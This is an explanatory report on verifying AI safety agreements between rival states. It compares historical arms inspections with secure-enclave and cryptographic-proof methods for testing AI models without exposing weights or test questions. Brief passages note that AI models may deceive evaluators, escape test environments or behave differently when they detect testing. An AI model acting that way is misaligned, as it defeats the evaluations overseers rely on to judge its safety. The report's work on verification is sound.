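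The Asia Society regards mistrust and strategic competition as more fundamental obstacles than bureaucracy, but argues that political will may lead nowhere without an office to act on it. It blames the lapse of the Geneva dialogue mainly on staffing, because diplomats and national security staff ran it without the technical bodies that could have turned it into regular work. A foreign government that waits months for an answer could mistake bureaucratic paralysis for a refusal. Appointing one lead office with testers attached would help, and would be much easier than building trust.

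### Chinese views of testing and pacing

Official Chinese documents cover many of the dangers that worry American developers. In an interview with The Indian Express, Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, says that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators or escaping from test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, is non-binding guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a company while it trains a model.

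China's binding rules give the state more access than American law gives CAISI. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. So a Chinese official may think the country already has outside testing, while an American expert thinking of embedded evaluators sees no independent testing.

Beijing objects more clearly to who writes the rules. After Amodei called for developers to pace frontier development, the state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei's essay combined its safety proposals with measures to keep China behind, such as blocking chip sales. The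 foreign ministry was more guarded. When asked about the proposals on 14 September, its spokesman criticised threat narratives and "vicious competition" but, as Zhao points out, took no position on any particular way of pacing development.

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed joint statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Asia Society considers people like them the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that official talks need, but they have no authority to negotiate. Researchers from the two sides have stayed in contact even when their governments were not talking. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare national rules for frontier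 AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Access to models is a harder subject for these researchers. Some Chinese scientists argue that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access. The argument is sound, and Western evaluators make it to American developers too. But the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret it as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Beijing has a similar worry because close cooperation between American developers and their government makes the developers look like part of the national security state.

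There is much less evidence of what smaller states want. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how suddenly these states could lose a model they depend on. The Asia Society suggests that this may push governments and companies to consider Chinese open-source models, which Washington cannot withdraw. Smaller states might therefore care more about guaranteed access than about taking part in joint testing, but this is a guess.

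### Why some American officials want to talk

Some former American officials favour talks with China mainly to learn about its AI rather than to cooperate. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue as a way to see where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding and failing. Without dialogue, she said, the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chow reported her remarks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (July 2026).

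This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it would confirm Beijing's fears. If one side values a meeting because it reveals the other's weaknesses, the other has good reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with weapons inspections. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, two of whom formerly worked on technology at the National Security Council and the Pentagon, give a less threatening reason to meet. They look for common cause with China on the danger of losing control of AI.

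It is harder to find officials who have said on record that the talks themselves are a risk. Trump came closest when he said that a leading country does not "open it up," but he was referring to sharing technology. American officials may disagree less about whether to hold talks than about what to offer in them.

### Disagreements about facts, interests and trust

Some of these disputes are about facts. Trump is confident that the United States leads in AI, but Seth (2026) reports a survey in which over a third of Americans said China is ahead. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If he is right, Americans who refuse restraint because they fear losing a race to build it are misjudging China. Shared evidence, such as published evaluations and tests that both sides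 accept, can help resolve these disputes, though perhaps slowly. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

Better evidence would not settle a conflict of interests. OpenAI and Meta could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whose launch should wait. Settling such disputes requires a bargain over how to share the burden, such as a threshold that applies to every company or some benefit for those that accept a delay. China's objection to rules drafted without it is partly a conflict of interests. Including China in the drafting would address some of that objection, but not the complaint about chips.

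Mistrust can block a deal even when the parties agree on the danger and would both gain. A poll by America's New Majority Project, published in or before July 2024, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. People with that view need a way to catch cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, reviews ways to verify compliance.

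The remedies can conflict. For example, granting the Chinese scientists' request for access would improve the evidence, but it might also help China catch up, and it would require Washington to believe that the testers only wanted to test.

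## What made rival states accept inspection in the past?

In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resisted on-site inspections so firmly that the United States settled for a treaty that still allowed underground nuclear tests. In 1988, American scientists lowered a cable into the ground beside a Soviet nuclear bomb and measured the explosion. Rival states have also opened chemical plants, airspace and missile bases to each other's inspectors, but they have refused to open biology laboratories.

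### A limit that nobody could check

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other from abroad with seismometers, which record waves travelling through the ground. A formula then converts the size of the waves into the force, or yield, of the explosion:

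M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the measured magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past tests of known yield, and the correction allows for differences in the rock under each test site. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion there registers a lower magnitude than one of equal yield at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska for which the Nevada formula would have given a yield of 300 kilotons.

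To get the correction right, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet tests. The treaty provided for an exchange of this information, but only after both countries ratified it. Some senators were reluctant to approve a limit they thought the United States could not verify, so it did not get the data that would have improved verification. Both countries said they were keeping to the limit anyway.

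In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to avoid missing a violation. The result was a series of false alarms. During the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. British seismologists calculated lower yields, and *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, says experts eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation but did not rule out a few slight ones.

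American officials also exaggerated how easy it would be to cheat. Their yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and it was just as likely to be measured at more than 600.

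Better seismic methods could have narrowed the range. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, combining them gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of e^(ln K/√Z). For example, three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Ronald Reagan preferred CORRTEX, an American technique for measuring the size of nuclear explosions, and invited Soviet observers to watch it at a test in April 1986, according to Hansard (1986), the British parliamentary record. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

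The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which it said was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Soviet officials wanted to use seismometers, which could work from many miles away. Each choice suited its side's wider aims. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to ban nuclear tests altogether, and seismometers could help detect secret tests. CORRTEX couldn't be used for this because it requires advance notice and a hole next to the bomb. A former Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration said in 1988 that opponents of a complete ban saw this weakness as an advantage.

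The two governments agreed to try both methods. Their December 1987 pact let each side measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They signed a detailed agreement in Moscow the following May, and in June they exchanged the yield data they had promised in the 1974 treaty.

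The first joint test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams attended both tests with their own equipment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

The Nevada result was awkward for American officials. CORRTEX put the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, and they had spent years treating similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured the explosion at 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and they may well have been right, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from about 108 to 182 kilotons.

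After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990, the Senate approved the treaty that September, and it took effect in December. The rules allowed both methods for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for tests above 35.

The main secret was the design of the bomb. Under the rules, published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, a country about to conduct a test had to describe the surrounding rock and the hole, but it had to give only the external dimensions of the canister that held the bomb. Van der Vink and Paine note that placing the bomb at one end of the canister could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The rules therefore limited the canister to 12 metres in length in a standard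 test. This gave the testing country less freedom in arranging the explosion, but inspectors did not need to look inside the canister.

The host country could also escort the inspectors everywhere, examine their equipment, search their luggage and require devices that stopped their instruments from collecting more than the agreed data. Even so, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that Soviet intelligence might exploit the visits, and complained that American agencies had not finished assessing the risk.

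The experiment gave both governments a procedure they had tried together, but it probably was not what first made them willing to cooperate. Ifft gives much of the credit to Gorbachev's openness to inspection. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had never really held back the American side, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the issue to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured such a ban, but the former Pentagon official's account supports their argument. A Soviet foreign ministry official said that the Soviet government accepted CORRTEX to avoid offending Washington while the two countries negotiated larger arms reductions.

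Some participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. There was little time to learn how useful the inspections were. Soviet teams monitored two more American tests under the new rules, but the Americans never monitored another Soviet test because the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

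### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had good reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a nuclear war. But explaining how to build one can reveal something about the weapon it protects.

Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States gave the Soviet Union "basic designs" in the early 1960s. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied several of these exchanges, says the Americans shared only the concept. Others date an American offer of the technology to 1971, though that may have been a separate episode. The Americans seem to have passed on the idea, but it is less certain that they handed over blueprints. The difference may not have mattered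 much for the earliest locks. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that once you had the concept, a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes.

Later locks on nuclear weapons were built deep inside them and were much harder to discuss safely. In the early 1970s American scientists helped France through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. American scientists used a similar approach in the 1990s when working with Russian colleagues on a system for monitoring stored warheads. It worked partly because the scientists already knew each other and had enough shared experience to understand a hint.

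In the early 1990s, China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the United States refused. American officials feared giving away too much about their own weapons, although one account says the Chinese scientists had asked about an older generation of locks. Ding thinks the lack of established relationships between the two countries' scientists made it harder to find a safe way to help. When the United States considered helping Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch".

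American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on less sensitive subjects between 1994 and 1998. They built a demonstration site in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer that was "eager to learn". But when an American laboratory proposed a joint seismic experiment in 1996, the Chinese institute declined, reportedly because the results might have revealed the yields of China's past tests. The Soviet Union had shared this kind of information in 1988.

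The exchanges stopped after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of using them to steal weapons secrets. Independent scholars later disputed many of the report's claims, but too late to prevent the political damage. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

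### How a chemical plant can admit inspectors and keep its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens much of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. Chemical companies advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections to find out what inspectors needed to see. They could have been powerful opponents, since inspectors might learn their recipes and production methods. But they wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, and the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out.

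Governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention worried that inspections would expose secrets at military sites. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any site on short notice, but by 1991 it wanted more protection for its own secrets. Britain had run practice inspections at its own sensitive facilities and found that inspectors could often check whether a site complied with the treaty without seeing unrelated secrets. The negotiators adopted this approach, known as managed access.

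A government that suspects another's pesticide plant is making nerve gas can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival in the country. The inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site while the two sides negotiate over which areas they may enter. They must get some access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of that arrival, and they normally have up to 84 hours to inspect.

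The plant's managers can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter a room. If the site has many similar buildings, the managers may ask the inspectors to choose a few at random. They can also limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned or controlled chemicals. The inspectors' instruments have a "blinded" mode for this, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. If the managers keep a room closed, their government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening there.

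Managed access still leaves room for obstruction. A few days may be enough to hide evidence, although traces of chemical agents are hard to remove completely. When the United States joined the treaty, its lawmakers barred samples from leaving the country for analysis and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other countries could copy these exceptions. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites, but by 2025 no government had requested a challenge inspection, so the hardest form of managed access remains untried.

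The principle has spread to other treaties. According to the text published by Uppsala University, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires inspectors to work in "the least intrusive manner possible" and to protect confidential information. The treaty has not taken effect.

### Why the United States refused the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that changes to the text would not solve the problem.

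The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also worried that it would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits to its sites, whereas chemical companies had supported inspection a decade earlier.

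The draft included managed access, which would have given the host of a routine visit wide discretion over what visitors could see. This protected secrets but strengthened the American complaint that the visits would find little. More access might have made the visits more useful, but the drug companies and the Pentagon would have liked them even less.

The difference between chemical and biological weapons explains part of this. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas takes tonnes of material, and an inspector can test for a known list of chemicals. A small sample of bacteria can quickly grow into a dangerous quantity, in equipment that also makes vaccines. A company's production strain may also be one of its most valuable secrets, and anyone who takes a sample can grow a copy.

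Defence secrets probably also influenced Washington's decision. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ production plant from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the research was defensive and legal. Inspectors might have asked awkward questions about it, though there is no proof that the projects determined the decision. Washington also had less reason to compromise if it believed, as Mahley said, that even a well-run system would not catch cheats.

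### A machine that answers yes or no

Managed access works less well when inspectors have to examine the secret object itself. A warhead's radiation can reveal the mass, age and composition of its nuclear material, so the host cannot safely show inspectors the measurements they need to confirm that a container holds a real warhead.

An information barrier takes the measurement inside a sealed system and displays only the answer to an agreed question. The inspector might ask whether the container holds plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material. The system shows a green light for yes or a red light for no. American scientists demonstrated a system like this to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in 2000. It had shielding against stray signals, memory that did not keep the data, and a monitor that shut the system down if it detected tampering.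 The two countries never used it under a treaty, because relations worsened and costs rose.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made this harder because it forbids Britain to help Norway learn how to make a bomb. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear power, British experts played the inspectors, and a radioactive source stood in for the bomb's nuclear material. The two teams also designed an information barrier together.

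Both sides had to trust that device. The host might fear that it contained a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors that the host had rigged it to show a green light for an empty box. So neither side could simply bring its own machine. The inspectors also could not take the device home afterwards to check it, because it might still hold secret data.

One solution is for the two sides to design the device together, build several copies from simple parts and let the inspectors choose among them at random. Suppose the inspectors pick one of ten copies for the measurement and take apart three others. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the inspectors have a 20% chance of using a rigged one. They then have a two-thirds chance of missing the other, so the host cheats undetected about 13% of the time. Rigging more copies, or only one, lowers the host's chance of success.

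The calculation assumes that taking a device apart always reveals whether it was rigged. But a tiny change inside a computer chip could be very hard to find, which is why designers prefer simple electronics. The device's test can also be too narrow. A green light for weapons-grade plutonium does not prove that the container holds a complete warhead, but every extra test risks revealing more about the warhead's design.

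### How inspection ends

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the idea as spying. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 after the Cold War, let its members do much the same with unarmed aircraft. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the country to be photographed could inspect the plane beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

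The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting observation flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and complained that Russia was using its own flights to study American infrastructure. Some American allies wanted to stay because they had fewer spy satellites and relied more on the flights. Russia withdrew in December 2021.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while the host kept the warheads covered, a form of managed access to some of the most secret objects in either country.

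The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing much of its data. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026.

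The inspections ended because of a pandemic and a war, not because the method of counting covered warheads had failed. The limits lasted three years after Russia stopped participating in the checks. Each side could still watch the other's missile silos from space, which probably made it easier to keep to the limits for a while without inspectors.

| Case | What was secret | Who objected | Safeguard | What decided it |
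|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test limit: inspection accepted, 1988–1990 | Bomb designs and past yields | American critics of seismic checks; earlier Soviet leaders | Measurement outside the canister; escorts | Gorbachev's openness and a shared trial |
| Weapon locks: idea shared with the Soviet Union | Weapon design | Little public evidence | Sharing the concept only | A common interest in preventing unauthorised use |
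| Weapon locks: refused to China, early 1990s | Weapon design | American officials | None that both sides accepted | Fear of leaks and few working relationships |
| Chemical weapons: accepted, 1993 | Industrial recipes and military sites | Governments worried about their own secrets | Managed access | Industry's help and the end of the Cold War |
| Biological protocol: refused, 2001 | Drug production and defence research | US government and drug companies | Managed access | A belief that it would expose secrets and catch few cheats |
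| Open Skies: abandoned, 2020–2021 | Military sites and infrastructure | The United States, then Russia | Checks on aircraft and sensors | Disputes over compliance |
| New START: suspended 2023, expired 2026 | Warhead and missile details | Russia | Covers and limited visits | The war in Ukraine |

Safeguards alone rarely persuaded a reluctant government to accept inspection. Negotiators offered managed access in both the chemical and biological weapons talks, but the United States accepted only the chemical inspections, which its industry also supported and which it was more confident would detect violations. The nuclear test limit became verifiable when leaders wanted an agreement for other reasons. These are a few well-known cases, though, and historians know much less about offers that governments turned down in private.

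### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both governments in the test treaty agreed that they were measuring the energy of an explosion in kilotons, but they still argued for more than a decade about how to measure it. Governments and developers have no comparable unit for AI. One evaluator may want to know what a model could do with expert help, while another may want to know how it behaves without supervision or whether its safeguards hold. Unlike bombs, models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

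Because AI models can be copied, inspecting them is less conclusive and more dangerous than inspecting nuclear weapons. Inspectors who count every missile at a base know roughly what that base can launch, but a developer can show inspectors one copy of a model and run a modified copy somewhere else. A spy who learns how a warhead works still needs plutonium and a factory, but one who steals a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. A drug company's production strain can also be copied, so it is a closer comparison than a warhead, and the failure of the biological protocol is more relevant to AI than the success of New START.

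Arms inspectors also had more time. Under the 1990 test rules, a country had to provide details of the site at least 120 days before a test that the other side planned to measure with CORRTEX. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced leading models within weeks of testing each other's in 2025. If two governments had to agree on a method for testing a model, its developer might already have replaced it by the time they did.

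Governments controlled the nuclear weapons they opened to inspection, but private companies hold the leading American AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies, because chemical companies helped design the inspections of their own plants. But nerve gas was not part of their business, so they lost little when governments banned it. Inspectors of an AI developer would be examining its main product, and a leak could help a direct competitor.

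Governments could still borrow the idea of a joint trial. American and Chinese evaluators could each test the same openly available model, compare results and try to explain any differences, as the two nuclear teams did in 1988. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, although both would still have to protect sensitive test methods.

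## Can tests be run without exposing secrets?

Suppose a government has 200 classified questions that measure how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, and it wants to use them to test a developer's model. The government won't send the questions, because they would reveal which steps it fears most and because the developer could train the model on them. The developer won't send the model's weights, because it fears someone will copy them.

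The worry about training is realistic even if nobody cheats, because test questions can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

A secure enclave may let the two sides run the test without exposing secrets. This hardware runs programs in encrypted memory, so even the company operating the computer can't read the programs or their data. It can take in secrets and release only the answer both sides agreed to share, as an information barrier does in warhead inspections.

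### The 200 questions in an enclave

An enclave's security starts at the factory. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, a test with the 200 questions would go roughly like this:

1. The developer rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
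2. Each side asks the enclave what software it is running. The chip replies with a signed hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side compares it with the fingerprint it expects, which it can ideally work out by building the software itself from public source code.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the government sends in the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
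4. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The model answers the questions, and a marking program scores the answers.
6. The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients.
7. The enclave shuts down. The key that encrypted its memory disappears too, so nobody can recover the weights or the questions from the machine.

Reviewing the code is difficult because code can contain secrets too. The software that runs the model may reveal how the developer designed it, and the marking program may reveal the right answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of those operations can send data outside.

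If all goes well, the government learns the result without seeing the weights, and the developer learns whatever part of the result the two sides agreed to share, without seeing the questions. Both also learn some things that encryption doesn't hide, such as how long the test took.

### How much the answer gives away

Even if the enclave protects the weights and the questions perfectly, the test result can still reveal too much. A result with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a single pass or fail reveals at most 1 bit, while 200 separate right-or-wrong marks reveal up to 200 bits.

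| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Low, medium or high in each of four subjects | 81 | 6.3 bits |
| Total score from 0 to 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| A separate mark for each question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

This limit holds even if one side is dishonest. If the government hid malicious code in its marking program, the program could fill the 200 marks with a piece of the weights instead of scores. But that piece would be a tiny fraction of the model, since 400 billion parameters stored at four bits each take up 1.6 trillion bits. The marks are sensitive mainly because real scores would show the government, which knows the questions, exactly which steps the model can help with. A developer that had never seen the questions would learn little from the same marks.

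The number of bits a test reveals does not measure how much harm they can do. A hostile government could learn from a single "fail" that a model is worth stealing. A developer could also learn a little more about the questions each time it submitted a slightly different version of its model, so the two sides need to agree on the number of runs as well as the form of the result.

Reporting only whether a model passed or failed has its own drawbacks. Suppose the government treats 120 or more correct answers as a sign of danger. A model that gets 119 right looks just as safe as one that gets 20. Luck can also affect the result, since a model with a 57% chance of answering each question correctly would still reach 120 about one time in five. And a developer told only that its model failed wouldn't know what to fix.

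An enclave that released only a single answer would also prevent anyone from spotting grading mistakes. OpenAI found its grader's errors on Claude's refusals in 2025 only by checking by hand, which would have been impossible in such an enclave.

A good compromise is to let the government read all 200 replies but give the developer only a rating in each of four subjects. The developer would give up little, because 200 replies are far too few to copy a model from. The government would still have to protect any dangerous instructions in the replies.

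### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data its users can't see, ran an early pilot in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used stand-ins for both parties' secrets. The small open model GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture.

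Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a larger model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave on Amazon's cloud had no graphics processor, the chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from the slower chip, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They expect an enclave with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about five times.

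The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave without seeing its weights. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own questions about harmful content. Google could see neither the questions nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

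Trask and colleagues say that running the model in the enclave slowed it by less than 5%. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, much as in 2024.

A suspicious government would probably not accept the pilot's terms, though. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against its users, but in this test Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and its own services checked the signed hashes. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it would have been too hard to replace with public code, but agreed to go ahead. For classified questions, a government could reasonably insist on a different cloud company or its own data centre.

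The model was also small enough to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of the largest models fill several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips, all inside one protected system. Trask and colleagues describe that as the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between so many chips could leak secrets.

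Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests where the model, data or questions must stay confidential, for national security or other reasons (NIST's *Announcement* (2026)). CAISI has not announced a test of a frontier model in an enclave.

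### Proving which model answered

A developer can also use cryptographic proofs while keeping the weights on its own machines. It publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. After the model answers a question, the developer proves mathematically that the answer came from those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

These proofs have become much faster to produce. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second from the same model on a single graphics processor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*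 (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. At those speeds, the developer could prove all 200 answers in about half an hour, and the government could check them in an hour.

Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it. That would be too expensive for every customer request but affordable for 200 test questions. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the cost of a proof for a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $13 for 200 requests of that length. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

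The developer has to run the model, so it sees every question the government asks. A proof protects the weights and shows which model answered, but it doesn't keep the test secret from the developer.

FlashProve also works only with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, far too short for a hacking test in which a model works for hours. It proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and that version's answers can differ from those customers get. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's first choice at every word. Such a mismatch does not show that anyone swapped the model, so a developer that wanted to prove its answers would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance.

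### Doing without special hardware

The government and the developer could instead hand everything to a neutral tester. This is the most flexible arrangement because a person who can see both the questions and the replies can follow up on a strange answer, unlike a marking program. But the tester would hold both secrets, so a break-in or disloyal employee could expose both. The tester would also need staff whom the government would clear to read classified material and the developer would trust with its weights. Anthropic would not even tell METR's embedded evaluators the architecture of its models.

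For rival states, the usual model for a neutral tester is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods might apply to AI. A country gives away much more by handing over a frontier model than by sharing its list of nuclear sites, so an AI testing agency would need to earn more trust than the IAEA did.

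The government could also describe the skills it tests and how it marks answers, and leave the developer to write its own questions, so neither side would share anything secret. An honest developer would get a better test, but the government would have to take the result on trust, or might never see it.

In a fourth arrangement, two governments could swap test questions and each run the other's on its own country's models. Neither side shares its model weights, but each sees the other's questions and could report false results. This might suit allies, or rivals who use questions they no longer mind exposing. A developer could make its reported answers more credible by adding cryptographic proofs.

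| Arrangement | Who sees the 200 questions | Who sees the weights | Can the government check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Only the government | Only the developer | Yes, if it trusts the hardware and code |
| Cryptographic proof | Both sides | Only the developer | Yes, for short answers |
| Neutral tester | The government and the tester | The developer and the tester | Yes, if it trusts the tester |
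| Exchange of methods | Only the government | Only the developer | No |
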